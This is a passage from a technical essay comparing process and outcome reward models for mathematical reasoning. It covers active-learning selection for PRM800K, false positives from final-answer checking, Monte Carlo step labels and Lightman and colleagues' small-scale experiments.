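Newer language models seem less sensitive to the problem. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained one model on examples selected using another. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which share the transformer design of most current language models. They tested 72 combinations of models, tasks and selection methods, each from 20 different starting samples, and measured performance as the dataset grew to 1,500 labels. Compared with randomly chosen data, the transferred data did better in 40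 combinations, worse in 17 and about the same in 15. When they left out the results from the first 500 labels, it did better in 56 and worse in 5. Transfer tended to work better when the two models would have selected similar examples in a similar order, although the correlation was weak.

The ORM and PRM in the 2023 experiment started from the same language model, so the milder transformer results may be the better guide. But in both studies, the successor learned from the same kind of label as the selecting model. An ORM trained on PRM800K would learn from solutions chosen for the value of their step labels, which neither study tested. This would probably put the ORM at a disadvantage, but these studies can't show how large it would be.

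### Why reweighting can't repair the dataset

Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. If a pool has 60 correct and 40 wrong solutions, and a selection rule is six times as likely to draw any given wrong solution as any given correct one, a small sample will be about 80% wrong. If each wrong solution counts for a sixth as much as a correct one, wrong solutions make up 40% of the total weight, as in the pool.

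Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for active learning, where each item can be chosen only once and the probabilities change as the model learns. If the pool has N items and the learner chooses M of them, the weight on the m-th choice is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the learner made that choice. If every remaining item is equally likely, the weight is 1. Suppose the learner will choose 100 items from a pool of 1,000, and it makes its first choice with probability 0.004, four times the rate for random selection. That item gets a weight of 0.32.

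For any fixed model, the weighted average of its losses (its errors on the chosen items) equals the average loss across the whole population in expectation, but only if every remaining item has some chance of being chosen each time. Top-K selection breaks this condition because it always chooses the highest-scoring items and never the rest. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then omits the ignored items' entire contribution to the average. In the example above, a rule that chose only wrong solutions would provide no information about the 60 correct ones, however we weighted the others.

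PRM800K contains some correct solutions, but they don't solve the problem. Those in phase 2 were added by hand or got in through grading errors, so their selection probabilities are unknown and can't be used to calculate weights. The convincing wrong solutions also can't represent the obviously wrong ones, which the loop skipped.

Reweighting would have been possible if the loop had chosen items at random a small share of the time, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. If the learner in the earlier example did this for 10% of its choices, every item would have at least a 0.0001 chance of being chosen first. An item chosen with that probability would get a weight of about 9, so a few unlikely choices could strongly influence the result.

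Even with suitable weights, the correction might not produce a better reward model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, it improved simple linear regression, but neural networks trained with the weights did about the same or slightly worse. Neural networks tend to fit their training data too closely, which makes them look better than they are. Training on unusually hard examples has roughly the opposite effect, so the two biases partly cancel out. The networks tested were small image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters, so large language models may behave differently. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights more confidently for testing a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern.

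### Measuring what selection adds

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of selection more directly in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, by training the same kind of PRM on selected solutions and on random ones. Their PRM has several output layers that each predict whether a step is correct. They select a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction is not confident enough or the predictions disagree too much. A larger language model, QwQ-32B, supplies the labels.

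With a pool of 100,000 solutions, training on the selected data matched training on the full pool with half the labels. At that budget, it beat random selection by 3.3% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Duan and colleagues then applied the method to just over a million solutions and kept 563,030. To check that the benefit didn't come only from a good pool, they drew 256,000 solutions at random from the selected set and another 256,000 from the whole pool. They labelled both sets with the same model and continued training from the same PRM. The selected solutions again gave better results. OpenAI had no such matched comparison of selection methods for its full-scale loop.

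Unlike OpenAI's, their selection rule ignores the final answer, so it can choose correct solutions as well as wrong ones. But it also skips any solution the PRM is confident about, even if the PRM is wrong. OpenAI was looking for these confident mistakes, and it found them by checking the final answer.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem. The verifier checks each solution several times, and human experts label the solutions on which its verdicts disagree most. To guard against overconfidence, the experts also label a small share of solutions on which the verdicts agree, so solutions that the main rule would ignore have some chance of being selected. The process produced more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. The verifier improved over successive rounds, but the training data also grew in each round, so the results don't show how much of the improvement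 came from selection.

Duan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that selection alone can improve a PRM. They did not train an ORM on solutions selected using the ORM's own uncertainty, so their experiment cannot show how much of the PRM's lead in 2023 would have remained if each reward model's training data had been selected this way.

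## Right answers from wrong reasoning, as training labels and as test scores

The 2022 and 2023 experiments both used final-answer checking to label the ORM's training data and to grade the solutions that the ORM and the PRM picked. A false positive, such as the face-mask solution that relied on there being "2 days in a day", can therefore teach the ORM that a flawed solution is good. It can also distort the test, because it counts as correct for any reward model that picks it and a PRM gets no credit for rejecting it.

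### One check, used twice

The ORM has an advantage on a final-answer test because it has learned to predict exactly what the test measures, while the PRM has learned to predict whether the steps are sound, which is slightly different.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the generator attempts each of 100 problems several times. On 60 problems, some attempts reach the right answer through sound reasoning, but a fifth of the attempts with right answers use flawed reasoning. On another 10, a fifth of the attempts reach the right answer, all through flawed reasoning. On the remaining 30, every attempt is wrong. One judge recognises right answers perfectly and ignores the reasoning, while the other recognises sound reasoning perfectly and picks an attempt at random if it finds none.

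| | Answer judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks with the right answer | 70 | 62 |
| Picks with sound reasoning | 48 | 60 |

Each judge is perfect at its own task and wins the test that matches it. OpenAI's PRM won in 2023 on a test that suited the ORM, so this bias probably made the PRM's lead look smaller. False positives could also give an ORM a less clear training signal, making it worse at predicting final answers. Testing this requires changing only the ORM's labels, which Lightman and colleagues did on small models, using outcome labels from a large one.

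Sampling more solutions doesn't solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues analysed a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each solution. If it accepts every good solution and a share α of the bad ones, the chance that best-of-N picks a good solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows, where p is the share of the generator's solutions that are good. Say 40% of solutions are sound, 10% are flawed but end correctly, and 50% end wrongly. A reward model that accepts every right answer accepts 10 of every 60 bad solutions, so α is 1/6 and the limit is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. A final-answer test would give the same reward model 100%. Rejecting good solutions by mistake does less harm, because with enough samples a good one eventually gets through.

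### How common false positives are

The most detailed counts come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the error-finding benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team that Duan and colleagues used. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the earliest error in each one, with the help of a reference solution.

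| Source of problems | Right answers checked | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K figure is close to the trace errors of 3.5% and 4.4% in the 2022 experiment, so false positives can't have had much influence there. They could have had more influence in the 2023 experiment, which used MATH.

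The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the team discarded about 30% of solutions, and these probably included more than their share of flawed ones. The team discarded a solution when no three out of five annotators agreed on it. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

However, ProcessBench has a strict standard that counts leaving out a necessary justification as an error. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. They still found false positives on MATH, Omni-MATH and AIME, with more on the harder benchmarks. Using a reward model to pick from more samples raised accuracy, but a gap remained between the automatic score and the annotators' score.

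The two studies differ on whether the false-positive rate depends on the generator. Zheng and colleagues found no generator with a notably higher rate than the others. Wang, Yang and colleagues found large differences on AIME, where Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate than a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made more logical errors. If the rate does depend on the generator, the quality of an ORM's labels depends on which model wrote its training solutions.

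### Why one paper finds almost none

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the rate of mismatches between answer and reasoning was "extremely low" in mathematics for every model tested. But when models judged which of two responses was better, they often picked the right one for bad reasons, 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper's explanation is that a judge choosing between two options can easily guess right, while a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the correct one.

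Problem difficulty explains some of the disagreement, since this paper tested only MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. It can't explain all of it, because Zheng and colleagues found flaws in 18.8% of right answers on MATH too. Differences between the models probably explain more. ProcessBench's solutions came from open models from 2024, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger models make fewer mistakes of any kind on MATH.

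The grading also differed. ProcessBench used human experts, while Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution. They checked Gemini's grading on 49 critiques of paired responses, which is a different task from finding a gap in a derivation. Language models can be poor at finding such gaps, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o did not detect false positives satisfactorily.

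Gemini can do better with more guidance. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, gave it a list of typical flaws to look for, and its verdicts then matched those of human experts well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). With this grader they found many false positives on four benchmarks, including MATH-500. But their generator was much weaker, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final-answer rewards. They also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 1,024 attempts succeeded. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A large gap on this measure is therefore weak evidence of how many individual right answers are flawed.

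Their human annotators sorted 131 flaws from model solutions with correct answers into six types. The most common (34 cases) was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Neither type requires a lucky guess, so a large range of possible answers doesn't prevent them.

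In 21 cases, the solution jumped to the correct answer from reasoning that didn't lead there, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step". When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. This evidence is only a correlation, but the model may have memorised some answers during pre-training, which would let it answer correctly even when there are too many possible answers to guess.

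Stronger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates aren't typical, because the problems were chosen to produce false positives.

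Both findings can be true if false positives are rare when a strong model solves problems well within its ability and the grader overlooks small omissions, but common when the problems are hard for the model and the grader is strict. The 2023 ORM was trained on an older model's attempts at MATH problems, so 18.8% is probably a better estimate of the false-positive rate in its labels than "extremely low", although the solutions came from different generators.

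### Monte Carlo step labelling

Final-answer checking can also affect a PRM's training data, because many developers replace human step labels with Monte Carlo labels, as Li and colleagues did. The procedure works like this:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model continue from there several times, usually eight, until it reaches an answer.
3. Compare each answer with the reference answer.
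4. Turn the results into a label for the step.

If k continuations produce the answers r₁ to r_k, and J is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated success rate after step t is

ĉ_t = (J(r₁) + … + J(r_k)) / k.

A soft label is this number. A hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "incorrect" if they all fail. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations, which cost much less than an expert but still take a lot of computing.

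In the pencil problem, the third step contains the error 60 − 42 = 28. If two of eight continuations correct the error and reach the right answer of 36 dollars, while the other six carry it through to 56, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is "correct", even though the step is wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of self-correction as a source of false labels.

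The opposite mistake happens when a sound step gets the hard label "incorrect" because a lot of difficult work remains after it. If the continuing model succeeds from there only 20% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. More continuations would make this mistake rarer but would label more wrong steps "correct". If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 16 continuations, that rises to 81%.

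Both mistakes happen because the method estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed from this point, rather than whether the step is correct. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is called a value, and a function that predicts it is a value model. The value depends on which model continues the solution, even though a step such as 60 − 42 = 28 is wrong whichever model continues from it.

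*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured these mistakes by running four continuing models on ProcessBench and comparing the results with human labels. On problems that were hard for a model, it tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. On problems that a strong Qwen model usually solved, it mostly placed the first error too late, because it corrected errors as it continued. A better continuing model therefore doesn't necessarily give cleaner labels, since it is also better at correcting errors in the steps it is given.

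### Three sources of labels and two tests

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), also from Qwen, compared Monte Carlo labels with two alternatives. They started every PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One learned from Monte Carlo labels; another from judgments of each step by a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; a third from the human labels in PRM800K; and a fourth from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels.

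The first test was best-of-8, graded by final answer and averaged over seven benchmarks. The second was ProcessBench, where the PRM had to locate the first wrong step in each flawed solution and classify each sound solution as error-free. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, which is low if either is low, so a PRM can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

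| Labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority vote | none | 66.2 | not applicable |

Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the first three PRMs in opposite orders. A team that ran only best-of-8 would choose Monte Carlo labels, while one that ran only ProcessBench would pay for human labels. Majority voting beat all four PRMs on best-of-8, so by that test neither team should use a PRM.

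Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to false positives. A PRM that is good at finding flaws gives low scores to flawed solutions with right answers, which lowers its best-of-8 score relative to that of a more tolerant PRM. The PRMs do differ in tolerance. On ProcessBench's 94 flawed MATH solutions with right answers, the PRM trained on human labels correctly located the error in 50.0%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels did so in 9.6%.

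This explanation is plausible, but only one contrast in the table is close to a matched comparison. The Monte Carlo and model-judge PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions. Switching to the judge lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6 points and raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4, as expected if the explanation is right. However, the labelling model changed along with the labelling method, because the judge was a different model from those that wrote the continuations. The 0.6-point gap is also small and was reported without a range.

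The human-labelled set differs in almost everything else. It covers only MATH problems, another company's model wrote its solutions, and OpenAI's selection loop favoured convincing wrong answers. Its size is also hard to compare, because PRM800K has only 75,000 solutions, so the 264,000 samples apparently include partial ones. A Qwen mathematics model wrote the best-of-8 solutions, and closely related models had written the 860,000 training solutions, so the Monte Carlo and judge PRMs were scoring solutions similar to those they had trained on. ProcessBench scores PRMs on finding the first error as a human would mark it, which is also how OpenAI's labellers had worked.

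There are two other reasons for caution about the best-of-8 ranking. The Monte Carlo PRM led the human-labelled one by only one point on average, and about two-thirds of that lead came from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 and 37.1. The gap between the two Monte Carlo datasets was larger, at 1.6 points, so changing the data while keeping the same kind of label made more difference in this test than switching to human labels and different data.

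The human labels' lead on ProcessBench is harder to explain away. They beat the team's own Monte Carlo data by 16.4 points, with fewer samples and a narrower range of problems, and the lead was largest on the two Olympiad benchmarks, which are unlike most of PRM800K. On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM located 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the human-labelled PRM located 29.8% and accepted 86.3%. We would expect the Monte Carlo PRM to reject many sound solutions to hard problems if continuations from correct steps often fail. The Math-Shepherd PRM had the opposite fault, accepting 95.0% of sound solutions but locating only 4.0% of the errors.

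Monte Carlo labels were still useful when combined with the judge's. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the first error, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after this filtering, although the two had differed little before. The filtering probably removed enough noise for the difference to show.

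The team used a larger filtered dataset to build a 72-billion-parameter PRM and compared it with Qwen's ORM of the same size. In best-of-8, the PRM scored 69.3 and the ORM 68.9, but on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM only 38.9. The comparison is between whole pipelines, and ProcessBench is poorly suited to testing an ORM, which had to score each partial solution as if it were complete. Still, the example shows that a final-answer test such as best-of-8 may reveal little about a reward model's ability to find errors.

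### How the scoring rule favours one kind of label

Lightman and colleagues found little difference between multiplying a PRM's step scores and taking the lowest, but they tested this only with human step labels. With Monte Carlo labels, it may be better to use only the last step's score.

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of solution A at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and those of solution B at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. If each score is the chance that the step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them, and B ranks higher, with 0.29 to A's 0.22. If each score is instead the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the final scores give A a 90% chance and B a 60% chance. The earlier scores are then outdated forecasts of the same event, and multiplying them in penalises A for its low early scores.

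Zhang and colleagues tried all three rules in best-of-8 with two generators. The results below are for two PRMs that started from the same model, one trained on PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd.

| Generator | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| 72 billion parameters | Human | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
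| 72 billion parameters | Monte Carlo | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.3 |

With the smaller generator, the PRM trained on human labels scores 0.6 points higher than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels under the product rule, but 0.7 points lower under the last-step rule. An experimenter who used the same rule for both PRMs, as a matched comparison might seem to require, would decide the winner by choosing the rule. If each PRM uses its best rule, human labels give 65.6 and Monte Carlo labels give 65.4, practically a tie. This comparison would be fairer, provided the experimenter chose the rules on separate problems, not on the test itself.

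Last-step scoring is not consistently better, however. With the larger generator, the product is slightly better for Monte Carlo labels too. Even on the smaller generator's solutions, another PRM trained in the same general way, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, scored 64.9 with the product and 63.1 with the last step. The theoretical argument for the last step holds if the scores estimate future success well, but the scores of real PRMs may not be accurate enough.

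With some PRMs, a solution's score depends heavily on the last step even when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum. Both rules depend strongly on the lowest step score, so Zhang and colleagues checked where it fell. In four of the public PRMs they examined, it fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step of a seven-step solution, the figure would be about 14%. They conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N makes them more like ORMs.

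The training labels are a simpler explanation for at least some of this. A solution's last step states its answer, leaving nothing to continue, so the Monte Carlo label for that step only records whether the final answer is correct. One of the four PRMs, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and two others, both called EurusPRM, derive their step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels. An experiment that pits one of these PRMs against an ORM therefore compares two ways of using the same information about final answers. It doesn't measure what step labels from people would add.

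## Repeating the comparison with a large model as the labeller

To find out how much of the PRM's lead came from its step labels, Lightman and colleagues needed reward models that differed only in their labels. Paying people to label a new dataset for each one would have cost too much, so they had their finished large PRM label the training data for much smaller reward models. A model that replaces human labellers is a labelling model (often called an oracle in papers), and training smaller models on its labels is synthetic supervision. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had similarly used a large reward model in place of human preferences to study what happens when developers optimise a model too hard against a reward model.

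The large PRM judges every step of a solution in a single pass, so each label takes very little compute. The largest small-scale dataset had 200 solutions per problem. If it covered the same 12,000 training problems as the large-scale experiment, it contained 2.4 million solutions, 32 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K.

### How the experiment works

The small models were similar in design to GPT-4, the base of all the large-scale models, but their pretraining used about 200 times less computing power. One of them served as the generator. The experiment had six stages:

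1. The small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each training problem.
2. The large PRM read each solution and gave every step a probability of being wrong. A step counted as incorrect if this probability was above 20%, and otherwise as correct.
3. For the step labels, the researchers kept the verdicts up to and including the first incorrect step and dropped the rest, as they had with their human labellers.
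4. For the large-model outcome label, they marked the solution correct only if every step had passed.
5. For the final-answer label, they ignored the large PRM and had a program compare the solution's answer with the reference answer.
6. They trained a separate small reward model on each of the three sets of labels and tested it by best-of-500.

If n₁ to n_T are the large PRM's probabilities that steps 1 to T are wrong, the large-model outcome label is

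y = "correct" if max(n₁, …, n_T) ≤ 0.2, and "incorrect" otherwise.

This label follows entirely from the step verdicts, so the PRM and this ORM learn from the same judgements. The ORM lacks only the location of the first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues describe the 20% threshold as arbitrary. They set it well below 50% because the large PRM was slightly biased towards labelling steps correct.

### One solution under all three kinds of label

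Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all real solutions of 2x³ + 5x² = 3x² + 12x. The solutions are 0, 2 and −3, so the answer is −1. The small generator might write the six steps below. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | The model's working | Probability of being wrong | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract 3x² from both sides: 2x³ + 2x² = 12x | 0.01 | correct |
| 2 | Divide by 2: x³ + x² = 6x | 0.02 | correct |
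| 3 | Divide by x: x² + x = 6 | 0.35 | incorrect |
| 4 | Rearrange and factorise: (x + 3)(x − 2) = 0 | 0.05 | none |
| 5 | So x = −3 or x = 2 | 0.12 | none |
| 6 | The sum is −3 + 2 = −1 | 0.04 | none |

Step 3 is a mistake because x could be 0, and dividing by x loses that solution. The final answer is still right, because leaving out 0 doesn't change a sum. The three reward models therefore learn different things from the same text:

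| Labels | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|
| Large-model step labels | correct, correct, incorrect |
| Large-model outcome label | incorrect |
| Final-answer checking | correct |

This result depends on the threshold. The large PRM rated step 3 as more likely right than wrong, so with a 50% threshold every step would have passed and the solution would have been approved under all three kinds of label.

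If the model had instead made a slip in step 6 and answered −5, final-answer checking would also have marked the solution incorrect. The two outcome labels differ only when the large PRM's assessment of the reasoning doesn't match the correctness of the final answer. Usually the solution is a false positive, which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. But the large PRM isn't given the reference answer, so it also labels a solution with a wrong answer correct if it misses the mistake.

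### Step labels win on shared solutions

Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM beat both ORMs at every dataset size. With 200 solutions per problem, the ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers. They plotted the results but didn't give the scores, and the graph's axis runs from 25% to 60% of problems solved.

Each point on the graph is an average over three random seeds, shown with the standard deviation between them. As at large scale, that standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty from testing on only 500 problems. The differences between reward models are more certain than their scores, since all of them were tested on the same problems. The PRM also scored highest at every size, which strengthens the result, although a quirk of the test set could affect every size in the same way.

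The size of the gap depends on N, the number of solutions sampled per problem. When N is 1, there is only one solution to select, so all reward models tie. In the large-scale experiment, the PRM's lead over the ORM grew with N, so best-of-500 probably shows a larger gap than best-of-10 would.

Lightman and colleagues explain the PRM's success in terms of credit assignment, which they think is especially difficult on hard problems. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so labelling another one "incorrect" adds little information. If 5% of the solutions to a problem are correct, that label carries only −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, and doesn't show where the first mistake is.

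The result also shows that a reward model doesn't need to be as large as GPT-4 to benefit from step labels. This makes it less likely that the 2022 tie came from using a weaker base model.

### Which ORM is the fairer opponent

Outcome supervision usually means giving one label to the whole solution and basing that label on the result rather than the working. Final-answer checking does both. The large PRM also gives each solution a single outcome label, but bases it on a judgement of every step.

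| Basis of the label | One label per solution | One label per step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | final-answer ORM | not tested |
| Reasoning | large-model ORM | PRM |

Monte Carlo step labelling would fill the empty cell. Without it, the experiment can't show whether knowing where a mistake is helps as much when the labels depend only on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues see a case for both ORMs. Final-answer checking is more explicitly based on outcomes, but its main weakness is false positives, which they think MATH arguably over-emphasises. The large PRM's outcome labels better represent outcome supervision in domains where false positives are rarer. They consider the ORM trained on these labels the more relevant baseline, but leave readers to decide. The choice depends on whether false positives are inherent to outcome supervision or peculiar to MATH, which their experiment can't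 settle.

The large-model ORM is the better baseline for testing whether it helps to know where a mistake is, because it differs from the PRM in little else. The final-answer ORM is more relevant to a developer who already checks final answers and is considering paying for step labels, because those labels would both locate mistakes and remove false positives.

It is less clear that MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives. Models get the right answer by luck even more often when they only have to choose between two responses. A baseline without false positives also leaves out the problem that step labels are supposed to solve.

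The ORM trained to predict final answers did worse than the ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels, even though the test graded solutions by their final answers, which should have favoured the first. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. That is plausible, since a reward model trained to give faulty reasoning high scores will also tend to do so when the reasoning leads to a wrong answer. But the large PRM was trained on 800,000 human step labels, and its outcome labels may pass on some of what it learned about reasoning in general. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

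### What the shared dataset equalises

The small-scale comparison removes most of the differences between the large-scale ORM and PRM:

| Difference at large scale | In the small-scale comparison |
|---|---|
| Which solutions the models learned from | the same for all three |
| Number of solutions | the same for all three |
| Selection of convincing wrong answers | none for any of them |
| Labeller | the same for the PRM and the large-model ORM |
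| False positives in the ORM's labels | fewer for the large-model ORM, unchanged for the final-answer ORM |
| Labels per solution | still more for the PRM |
| Passes through the training data | still two for the PRM and one for the ORMs |

The extra labels per solution are part of what process supervision means, so equalising them would remove part of the difference being tested. The extra pass through the data is a confound, though a small one. Lightman and colleagues say the three series differ only in the kind of supervision, but their appendices give different training schedules for ORMs and PRMs. They found that the second pass improved PRMs on small datasets and mattered less on large ones. It might account for a little of the PRM's lead at the smallest sizes, but probably not at 200 solutions per problem.

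This comparison is much better evidence for step labels than the large-scale result, provided the large PRM's labelling errors don't favour one side. It shows that the PRM can win without a specially selected dataset. It doesn't show how many of the 5.8 points at large scale came from the labels, because the models, the labeller and the amounts of data all differed.

### Adding active learning

Lightman and colleagues then measured how much selection adds. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. If a dataset was to have ten solutions per problem, they filled it as follows:

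1. They took the eight solutions with wrong final answers that the selector scored highest.
2. They took the two highest-scoring solutions among all those left, whether their answers were right or wrong.
3. The large PRM labelled all ten, and a new small PRM trained on the labels.

The 80/20 split was the same at every dataset size. It ensured that most solutions contained a mistake that was hard for the selector to spot, but allowed some correct ones.

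The 2.6-fold estimate of active learning's data efficiency comes from comparing the slopes of two straight lines fitted to the PRM's scores with and without active learning. By that estimate, a PRM trained on 10 selected solutions per problem should do about as well as one trained on 26 random ones. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gives neither the slopes nor a margin of error.

The factor of 2.6 is only a rough summary, because the two lines have different slopes. The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a constant factor would produce parallel lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a PRM scores 30 + 10 log₁₀ n when trained on n random solutions per problem, and 30 + 12 log₁₀ n when trained on n selected solutions. Reaching 42% then takes 10 selected solutions or 16 random ones, a factor of 1.6. Reaching 54% takes 100 selected solutions or 251 random ones, a factor of 2.5. The benefit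 of selecting solutions therefore depends on how much data the developer plans to label.

The benefit of selection must also shrink as the dataset uses up more of the pool, because a developer who labelled every candidate would not be selecting at all. With 200 selected solutions per problem, the PRM scored slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is that 200 is a large share of the 1,000 candidates, so the selected solutions are not diverse enough. There may also be too few wrong answers to choose from. The 80/20 split requires 160 of them, but if the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, 1,000 attempts include only about 100.

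Retraining the selector on the labels collected so far was unstable, for reasons the researchers couldn't diagnose, and brought no further gain. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence for this.

### No ORM had active learning

Lightman and colleagues trained only PRMs on the solutions selected by active learning, and report no ORM trained on them with either final-answer labels or the large PRM's outcome labels. The 2.6-fold estimate therefore applies only to step labels, and we can't tell whether selection helps them more than it would help outcome labels.

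An ORM would probably gain less from these particular solutions, for the same reason as with PRM800K. At least 80% of them have wrong answers, so an outcome label would carry at most 0.72 bits of information on average.

A fair test would let an ORM choose its own training data from the same 1,000 candidates. Work by Shen and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help, although they studied preference labels rather than final answers. They choose pairs of responses by Fisher information, which measures how much a label should reveal about a model's parameters. They argue that the best pairs cover a wide range of responses and have moderate differences in reward, so that the preferred response is not too obvious. Each label was more useful when they also compared responses to different prompts.

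The missing ORM matters most under the assumptions that Lightman and colleagues prefer. They favour the large-model ORM because it represents domains where false positives are rare. Many of those domains will also lack an answer key, so outcome labels will be about as expensive as step labels. A developer would then have as much reason to use active learning for an ORM as for a PRM.

### A different loop from the one behind PRM800K

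The 2.6-fold estimate doesn't tell us how much selection helped the large PRM either, because OpenAI had built PRM800K with a different procedure.

| | PRM800K | Small-scale active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting model | best large PRM so far | small PRM trained on one solution per problem |
| Retraining between rounds | yes, over ten rounds | no |
| Solutions chosen | highest-scoring wrong answers, plus some correct solutions added by hand | 80% highest-scoring wrong answers, 20% highest-scoring of the rest |
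| Solutions with right answers | 14.2% | at most 20% |
| Solutions per problem | about 6 on average, unevenly spread | the same number for every problem |
| Labeller | people | large PRM |

The two datasets have a similar balance of right and wrong answers, so the small-scale experiment is a reasonable guide to whether such a lopsided dataset can train a good PRM. It is a much weaker guide to the ten rounds of retraining, the part that failed at small scale. A selector trained on one solution per problem may also miss cruder mistakes than a large PRM would late in the process. If the factor of 2.6 carried over, PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would be as useful as about 195,000 random ones, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

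The small-scale results could have included a closer match to the large-scale comparison. PRM800K has about 6 solutions per problem, and the large ORM's training set had 100. The small-scale equivalent is a PRM trained on 6 selected solutions per problem against a final-answer ORM trained on 100 random ones. By the 2.6-fold estimate, that PRM should perform like one trained on about 16 random solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues plotted curves for both kinds of reward model but didn't discuss this pair or say whether the small-scale pipelines reproduced the large-scale win.

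### Beyond mathematics

All of these experiments used competition mathematics. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that nobody knew how broadly the results would generalise, and that it was important to test process supervision in other domains.

The active-learning result may be harder to transfer than the main one. Its selection rule has to identify solutions with wrong final answers, which requires an answer key, but people's step labels are most valuable in domains without one. The uncertainty-based rule of Duan and colleagues doesn't need an answer key, but they too tested it in mathematics.

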